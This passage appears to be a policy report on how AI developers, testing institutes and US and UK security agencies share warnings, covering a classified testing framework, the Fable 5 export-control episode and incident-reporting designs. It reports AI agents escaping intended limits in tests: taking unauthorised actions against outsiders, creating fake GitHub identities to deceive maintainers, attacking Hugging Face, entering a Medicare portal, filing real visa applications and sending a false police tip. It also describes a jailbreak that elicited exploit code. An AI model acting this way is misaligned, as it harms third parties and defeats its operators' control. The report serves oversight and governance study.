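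Like a tear line in an intelligence report, the method gives uncleared engineers information they can use without revealing the secrets behind it. It also lets people who know the secrets test what the engineers have built. It suits nuclear weapons particularly well, because one agency holds most of the sensitive knowledge and the physics changes slowly. It suits biology less well, because much of the dangerous knowledge is already in journals and no single agency could say where to draw the line between safe and dangerous information.

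### The British institute

The British government set up UK AISI inside its science ministry in November 2023. The institute grew out of a taskforce whose advisory board included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would work with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and, on crime, the Home Office. It is still not an intelligence agency. It hires researchers from universities and AI companies and publishes much of its work.

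Developers give the institute a lot of access, although no law requires them to. In 2025 OpenAI let it examine unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, switch some of them off, and read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

These tests can themselves be dangerous. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and turned off important safeguards to see how well they could hack. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to deceive the people who maintain real software. The institute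 said the actions came from a few connected behaviours and that it was building better network controls. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but before handing over a model, a developer might reasonably ask how the tester will contain it.

The British and American governments agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Their institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published joint results that autumn and winter. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best older model tested. Publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. Joint testing lets the institutes check each other's work and gives the developer a second opinion.

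Passing results to other countries is harder. The developer's agreement may not allow it, and Thurnherr warned that a company that lost control of its secrets this way might share less in future. Intelligence services generally expect anyone who receives a secret from them to ask before passing it on. American law also restricts sharing nuclear weapon designs with other governments, though Britain has an unusually broad exemption under a 1958 agreement. When the wider network of national AI institutes held its first joint test in November 2024, it used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, expects the United States and Britain to move further ahead of most other countries in what they know, because few foreign governments have much access to the leading models.

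Britain's position is also less secure than it looks. The American export order of 12 June 2026 covered every foreign person, including the British officials who had helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the intelligence agencies a formal part in deciding which models need testing. The order concentrates on hacking. It required the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber agency CISA to create a classified benchmark (a secret set of tests) within 60 days. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting several other officials.

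The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things:

- ask whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it
- work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. The 30 days come before release to partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

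The government has good reasons to classify the tests. Developers cannot train a model to pass questions they have never seen, and the questions might reveal which kinds of attack worry the government most. It is less clear why the threshold should be secret too, since companies need to know in advance whether the framework is likely to cover their models. They can ask the government, but only by telling it about a model still in development.

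A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws would help the NSA with both of its jobs. As in the trust game, a disclosure this valuable gives the agency more reason to break its word. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but developers could rely on those limits more easily if an outside body checked that the NSA followed them.

The order also disrupted the division of work within the government. In May, CAISI announced that it was the industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. A month later, the order gave it only an indirect role in the new process by making its parent body, NIST, one of several offices to consult. The May draft had not included NIST's role. According to Gizmodo's summary of the *Journal*, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

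### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and nearly two months before the framework was due. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, which went on general sale, has classifiers that block dangerous-looking requests. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

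According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to bypass the model's safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

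Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, worded their requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. According to a *Politico* account cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, and Dario Amodei resisted.

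The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that day.

Officials had some reason for alarm. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours, presumably in an authorised test (Defense One, 2026). If Fable 5's safeguards failed completely, anyone with an account might have a similar tool. But the order threatened to disrupt some of the NSA's own work with Mythos.

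#### The legal basis

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters are fairly common in the computer chip trade with China, where they usually concern specific buyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this letter. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

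The law firm points out several weaknesses in the letter. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, although a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration declined to enforce had covered model weights. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, but the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if it already had that power. The regulation about military intelligence names particular countries, while the letter covered Canadians and Britons too. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

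These are strong objections to the breadth of the letter. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services misusing the models had a factual basis. A narrower order, aimed at the countries the regulation names, would have been easier to defend in court but not much easier for Anthropic to obey, because Anthropic would still have had to screen users by nationality.

#### Anthropic's objection and the restoration

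Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws it exposed were minor. In its tests of other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything new. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent procedure set by law and based on technical facts.

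The government lifted the export controls in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

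By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests, so ordinary users paid part of the price. The company made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own engineers on hand to help.
- It will notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication and join the order's clearinghouse for software flaws.
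- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic is the only public source for CAISI's opinion. If its account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own experts thought well of the protections that the department had considered inadequate. The two views are compatible, since very strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model this capable.

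### What a working channel would have changed

Anthropic and the government already had several channels of communication in June 2026, but these did not prevent the withdrawal. CAISI's agreement with the company was nearly two years old, and Anthropic says it had spent the previous ten weeks working with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies on the new order. Hersman, who used to run a Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went along because they had no shared set of facts.

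More testing before the launch might not have helped. Fable 5 was released with this weakness despite thousands of hours of testing, and Amazon reported the problem afterwards. The two sides mainly lacked a procedure for handling a jailbreak found in a model already on sale. Officials could have given the report to Anthropic and CAISI and allowed them, say, three days to find out whether Fable 5 was doing anything that older models could not. The basic comparison evidently did not take long, since Anthropic claimed on the evening of the order that GPT-5.5 could do the same. Anthropic could have blocked the technique while the tests continued, and the NSA could have kept using Mythos.

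The two sides would also have needed to agree on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on the first two. But Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which suggests it was easy to use. An official worried about millions of users and a company worried about expert hackers could weigh those scores differently, but a scale would at least have shown them what they disagreed about.

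A better procedure might have made no difference if the facts were not the real issue. Just Security notes that some suspected the administration was singling Anthropic out after its dispute with the Pentagon. There is no direct evidence of this, and two things count against it. The government lifted the controls within three weeks and also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). However, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after its launch.

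A channel would therefore most likely have shortened the shutdown or replaced it with a quick repair. It could not have protected Anthropic from officials who had already decided that a model with Mythos's abilities should not be sold to the general public, whatever its safeguards.

### The secret framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but that the White House would not say what the final version contained. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and an official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. The next day officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

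People who know about the discussions have disclosed some of the terms. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, though one source said it did not clearly define either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies will review it in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it, and the company's employees may have only limited access in the meantime. Limiting their access could reduce the risk, which release tests usually miss, that a company uses a dangerous model internally for months before anyone outside sees it.

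Critics objected for different reasons. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who said that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter regulation, said rules meant to protect the public do not work if only the companies can read them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours less regulation, complained of a de facto licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, where people can question its decisions.

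Smaller developers, who were mostly absent when the leading companies discussed the terms, worry that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not sure whether they can submit their models for review. Omitting open-weight models also leaves out many of the Chinese models that concern Washington most, though their developers would be unlikely to volunteer.

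The secrecy probably does more harm than good. Publishing the procedure, the time limits and the rules for handling companies' secrets would not help an attacker, and the government could keep the tests themselves classified. Publishing them would also let a developer see whether officials were treating it like its competitors, one of the main doubts after the June order. None of the reported terms covers a jailbreak that appears after a model's release, although that was the problem in June.

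### The position by December 2026

At least five American developers had testing agreements with CAISI by the end of 2026, up from two at the start of the year. The government had previewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its launch on 9 July and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber later that month, so Anthropic and OpenAI were no longer the only developers offering early access. Intelligence agencies had gained influence over which models count as dangerous, and CAISI had reportedly lost its freedom to publish.

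Participation was still voluntary on paper, but a developer that refuses a review knows that Lutnick's department imposed controls on Fable 5 by letter. Lutnick ended those controls because his department judged that the risk had changed. He did not say that the department had lacked the authority to impose them, and it could send a similar letter to another developer without warning.

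## How do warnings pass between AI developers and security agencies?

A test before release shows officials what a model can do at that time. After that, they depend on someone telling them if a thief copies the model, a customer misuses it, or it does something its developer never intended.

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers. The developer's engineers shut it down, save the evidence and help the victim. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls this incident response. The developer then notifies an authority, which is incident reporting. Information sharing comes a month later, when the engineers tell competitors how the agent got out so that they can check their own tests.

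The Forum wants separate rules for sharing and reporting. Sharing runs in every direction and depends on goodwill, while reports usually go only to an authority, because a law or agreement requires them. If a remark at a sharing meeting could trigger a legal duty to report, companies would say less. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in keeping that duty narrow. But the US aviation regulator came to a similar view in 1976, when it put NASA in charge of pilots' voluntary reports.

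### Sharing among the developers

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to warn one another about the dangers of frontier AI. Six companies took part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that they exchange:

- weaknesses in models, such as a new jailbreak or a way to poison training data
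- threats, meaning attempts to get into a model or tamper with it, and who is behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at hacking, at helping to make weapons, or at acting without supervision.

The second category should help companies find out whether the same people are distilling several of their models.

A company that receives a warning may use it for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as testing models and building safeguards. This restriction addresses one concern in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, that a warning will help a competitor sell a better product. The restriction would be hard to enforce, because engineers who learn how another company's model fails will remember it when they design their own.

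The Forum published a progress update in February 2026 and a brief in May. The brief calls the first year's results promising and credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no figures or examples. The companies are assessing their own program, but the claim is plausible because the exchange resembles the arrangements that worked best in cybersecurity, in which a small group of skilled teams both give and receive information.

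Security agencies are not part of the agreement, although the Forum says it is exploring ways to share information with government. The pilot also leaves out SpaceX, which owns xAI, and the Chinese developers. A member that finds a dangerous jailbreak can alert five competitors through the Forum, but it must decide for itself whether to contact an agency and which one.

### What the government has set up

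In NSPM-11, a memorandum issued on 5 June 2026, the White House told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, working through the NSA's AI Security Center. The NSA opened that centre in 2023 as part of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The partners may share threat intelligence, attack a company's systems together to find weak points, vet its staff, protect its data centres and do security research that no company could do alone.

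Most of this is help the government would give companies to guard against theft. The section on partnerships has no procedure for a company whose own model is the danger. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term, except perhaps in the classified annex.

Another section required the government's personnel office to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of outside AI experts, also within 120 days. Officials could call on these experts for help understanding a warning. As with an AI version of JASON, experts with no financial stake in the answer would be hard to find.

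The president's order of 2 June created a clearinghouse for software flaws. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in mid-July the White House announced what appears to be this clearinghouse, a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share the flaws that AI models find and coordinate repairs. Somebody has to decide which repairs come first, because a single model can find flaws faster than engineers can fix them. The clearinghouse only handles flaws in other people's software, so a developer worried that its model might help someone make a virus would have to take that warning elsewhere.

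The ISAC for AI would reach more organisations, including banks and power companies as well as developers, because it would spread warnings about AI-related attacks among the industries that run critical infrastructure. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Department of Homeland Security to set one up with help from CAISI and the national cyber director. It might have the same weakness as the water industry's ISAC, where the utilities that most need warnings have no one to read them.

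The government's record on its own deadlines is mixed. The White House says it finished the secret framework for testing new models on time. The company partnerships and the expert reserve were both due by 3 October, but officials do not appear to have announced either. The partnerships may exist without having been announced, and a single planning meeting would arguably have met the requirement for the reserve. The plan for the ISAC set no date, and the centre did not seem to have been set up by early December.

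### How quickly developers gave warning in 2026

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had acted against outsiders during training or testing. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says that companies often disclosed these incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a founder of a security company counts about 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and believes the true number is above 80. About half affected somebody outside the company.

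The dates of four cases show where the time went.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help |
| OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | 84 days after the breach |
| Anthropic's model filed visa applications with the US State Department | May to August | Unclear | By October |
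| Anthropic's model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | About 28 September | Early October |

In the Philadelphia case, the tip went unnoticed at Anthropic for 72 days, and the company told the police within about a week and a half of finding it. A strict reporting deadline would have changed little, and better monitoring of the test would have helped more. California's law on frontier AI, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, counted from the day they discover it.

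The Medicare figure comes from the TechRadar article, and it does not show whether OpenAI was slow because of a technical failure to notice or because it chose to delay telling. The same article says Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face might have shortened those four days by sending a description of the attack to all the leading developers at once, so that each could search its own records for a match. None of the arrangements described so far clearly provides for a victim to warn developers in this way.

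*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and deserves credit for doing so, but it did not tell the public until October, more than four months after the earliest applications.

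The law did little in any of these cases. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified the European Union about the Hugging Face attack, while Californian officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold. No federal law defines an incident or specifies who should be told about one, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). By late November, Congress had passed none of the several bipartisan bills that would require reports, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

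In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and testing. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions, without being instructed to, that bypass its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside is affected. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking do not count. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could easily have become an incident, and give companies a way to report both to them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that developers should confirm they have contained an agent before it goes back to work.

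These definitions should make reports easier to compare. But the guidance is written for organisations that train and test agents, and a TechRadar article objects that none of the victims was doing either. A hospital that finds a strange intruder in its network would not learn from the guidance whom to call.

The Forum objects to tight deadlines for a different reason. It argues that a company that must explain an incident before it has finished investigating will send an unreliable account. European cybersecurity law deals with this by requiring reports in stages. An organisation it covers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A developer could meet a similar timetable even if its first message said only that one of its agents might have entered someone else's system.

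### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to enter other systems, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor examines it, and a committee of the board reviews all of this.

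Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to CNA, the companies agreed at the meeting on 3 December to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have held the first board reviews by then. If the monitoring works, companies should notice a stray agent sooner than Anthropic noticed the false police tip. The four layers do not specify when a company must tell the government what it has noticed.

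That job went to a task force. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, points out that this puts an intelligence official in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and the economy. The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees:

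| Committee | Head | His other job |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael | Head of technology at the Pentagon |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Head of the government's personnel office |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission |

A separate group under Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross oversees the accord. The president's science advisers will write a study of the risks.

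The Force has 120 days to report. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts them from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. Under its charter, the Force is considering whether the law should require developers to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get round safeguards, according to press reports summarised by Hindustan Times. Clayton has cited the visa applications as an example of why. But the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and Trump has rejected calls for more regulation. On 12 November Michael told the Force that he had made progress on national standards for reporting.

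Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Her worry is reasonable because the White House formally established the group for only 120 days. A company that shares confidential information with the Force cannot know who will hold it the following spring. In the repeated game described earlier, officials have little reason to keep their word when the arrangement is so short.

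### Can a confidant be a "cop on the beat"?

In a television interview on 17 October, Clayton said Americans want to know that the government is the "cop on the beat". He also asked for "candid and comprehensive" talks with the companies, MeriTalk (2026) reports. That week the Force's four leaders had warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

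Some regulators both receive companies' confidential information and have the power to punish them. One is the Federal Reserve, which Clayton has pointed to as a model. Banks talk to its examiners because the law lets the examiners inspect the books anyway and restricts what they may pass on. Federal officials have no comparable right to inspect an AI developer, so they rely much more on what the company volunteers.

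Whether threats make a company more open depends on how likely it is to be caught hiding an incident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses 5 if it reports an incident and 20 if somebody discovers that it hid one. Reporting is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. The chance was well above that for the attack on Hugging Face, which the victim noticed within days, but it would be below that for an agent's near-escape that only a few engineers knew about. If the government wants to hear about near-misses, it has to reduce the loss from reporting them. If that loss were 1, the company would do better to report whenever the chance of discovery was above 5%.

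For this reason, a legal duty to report, backed by penalties for delay, suits serious incidents that reach an outsider, while near-misses and worrying test results are better reported to a body that cannot punish anyone. The Forum also prefers voluntary channels for near-misses, and NASA's reporting system for pilots offers protection for mistakes but not for accidents or crimes.

The Force does not separate the jobs this way. Michael, who is designing the system for developers' warnings, serves alongside Ferguson, whose committee brings together the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Clayton says those two bodies will enforce the law against any wrongdoing. Michael also led the Pentagon's side in the dispute with Anthropic, so even if he is fair, the company might hesitate to tell him candidly about a model's faults.

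A federal promise would not be enough, because a state can still sue. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, including the Hugging Face attack, according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026). Californian officials had earlier said that the state's AI law did not require the company to report this attack, so a company may face a lawsuit over an incident it had no duty to report. Hoefer points out that a frank report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff needs to prove.

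The Force has begun to discuss legal protection. On 12 November it considered how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an undated item from the software company Emergent, says the Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI developers that report critical incidents. If that is right, developers would risk less by reporting to Washington, but the limit would not bind California or private plaintiffs. Only Congress could bind them, and it would have to decide what happens to people the agents had harmed. One compromise would be to keep the report out of court but let victims sue using evidence they found elsewhere.

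### Three designs for a better channel

Hersman, a former Pentagon official, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and intelligence agencies would exchange classified information every day. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and the responses to them, test results, and signs of foreign spying. Analysts would combine these reports with secret intelligence and send back assessments that engineers could use to design safeguards. She would start with biology because many systems already exist for sharing information about cyber threats, but almost none exist for biological threats.

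In 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, suggested a coordinator for dual-use capabilities. They borrowed the idea from software, where a person who finds a flaw can report it to an office that alerts whoever can fix it. Under their proposal, a developer, tester or outside scientist would report a dangerous new AI ability to the coordinator, who would warn the people who can defend against it. Microsoft's scientists warned the makers of DNA screening software without a coordinator, but they knew whom to call because they had studied that software. Someone who discovers a different ability might not know whom to warn.

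A third possibility is a neutral clearinghouse modelled on NASA's system, perhaps run by a non-profit. Developers would report near-misses to it, and its staff would remove the names, look for patterns and share the lessons with everyone.

| | Threat Fusion Center | Capability coordinator | Neutral clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow of information | Both ways, between companies and intelligence agencies | From the finder, through a government office, to defenders | From companies to a non-profit and back, without names |
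| Clearances | Needed by a small core of staff on each side | Needed only for weapons-related cases | None, so it cannot handle secrets |
| Antitrust | Small risk if companies' data mixes only inside the centre | Small risk, since competitors need not meet | Some risk, since competitors would pay for it and use it |
| Export controls | May need a new law | A problem when defenders are abroad or foreign citizens | A problem if reports contain technical detail |
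| Firewalls | Keep data from regulators, police and spies who collect intelligence | Keep the office apart from any that licenses or punishes | Keep agencies from demanding the original reports |

Export control is the most awkward of these obstacles. Hersman explains that a company that passes on a finding about a weapon may break the law and face civil or criminal penalties, so staying silent is safer. She wants a safe harbour like the one in the 2015 Act on cyber threats. Antitrust law is easier to satisfy. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break it. A fusion centre could also combine companies' data anonymously so that no company saw another's.

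Of the three, only the fusion centre could tell a company what a foreign weapons programme is looking for, but it would also be the hardest to staff. Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and limited to American citizens, with occasional briefings for others and tear-line versions for the rest of the company. People would rotate between companies and agencies, and companies might cover some of the cost.

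Hersman proposes strict firewalls for the centre. It would collect no foreign intelligence and take no part in law enforcement, and nobody could use its data to punish a company. But she recommends modelling it on the National Counterterrorism Center, which belongs to the office of the Director of National Intelligence. A centre placed in that office today would answer to Clayton, who also leads the Force. The firewalls would therefore need to be written into statute and checked by somebody outside his office. Hersman would also have companies help run the centre. This should stop agencies from taking information and giving none back, but it would let companies influence a body that assesses their own models.

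A coordinator could act faster and would need fewer secrets, but much would depend on which agency housed it. An intelligence agency would be tempted to keep a valuable capability to itself for a while, as the NSA did with its Windows flaw. A civilian body such as CAISI would therefore be a safer choice, although the June order reduced its role.

The neutral clearinghouse would be the most trusted channel, but it would also have the least power. Removing names protects a pilot because there are many thousands of pilots, but it would hardly disguise an AI developer when there are only about half a dozen, especially if the report mentioned a particular kind of model. The clearinghouse also could not tell a company who was attacking it. It would be most useful for minor but embarrassing incidents that a company would never report to a government office.

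These designs could coexist, since they carry different information. But a developer already has to choose between CAISI, the NSA's centre, the June clearinghouse, Michael's future system and several state offices. Three more bodies would make it harder for a worried employee to know whom to contact. The hotline that Wasil and colleagues recommended would help if its staff also decided where to send each warning, because the bodies could then stay separate without callers having to choose between them. Hersman recommends exercises with both officials and developers to find problems like this.

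Britain and other allies would probably connect to an American channel through existing ties, such as the one between CAISI and UK AISI. Hersman thinks a fully joint body would take too long to negotiate.

### Civil liberties

People tell AI models about their illnesses, debts and political opinions, often in more detail than they would put in an email. A channel that carries suspicious conversations to intelligence agencies might let the government read some of them without a warrant. Hersman proposes excluding logs that identify users. That would protect most people, but it conflicts with part of the centre's purpose, because an agency that wants to stop someone from making a weapon has to know who that person is. The company could report the suspicious pattern first and name the user only under a court order or when lives are in immediate danger. American law already sets roughly this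 rule for the contents of emails, with some other exceptions, but how far it covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled.

False alarms would probably far outnumber real ones, as in the earlier example of the nuclear classifier. Most would concern students, novelists and reporters, and some could end up in a government file. Human review before anything leaves the company would remove many. A short legal limit on how long agencies may keep the rest would also help, but it would have to be in a statute because the government can loosen its own guidelines. In 2012 it did so, extending the time the National Counterterrorism Center could keep information about Americans with no known link to terrorism from about six months to as long as five years.

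After the September 11 attacks, American states set up "fusion centers" to combine police and intelligence reports. A bipartisan Senate investigation in 2012 found that the centers' reports were often poor and sometimes infringed people's privacy, and it could not identify any terrorist plot they had helped stop. Defenders replied that the investigators had looked at only part of the centers' work. An AI fusion center would deal with fewer and more technical subjects, which should make the quality of its reports easier to judge.

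Agencies might also find new uses for the information. For example, conversations that a company shared out of fear about viruses could interest officials who deal with immigration or protests. The law can list the permitted purposes, as the 2015 Act does with no known harm to privacy. That record is only partly reassuring, because the Act mostly covers information such as the addresses of malicious servers, which reveals much less about a person than a conversation does.

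Users' conversations can reach the agencies even if no law creates a channel for sharing them. Anthropic passed on its findings about the Iran-linked user who compiled targeting handbooks, and other developers can do the same under their own policies. Users can't learn how often this happens unless the companies publish the figures, which a law creating a channel could require.
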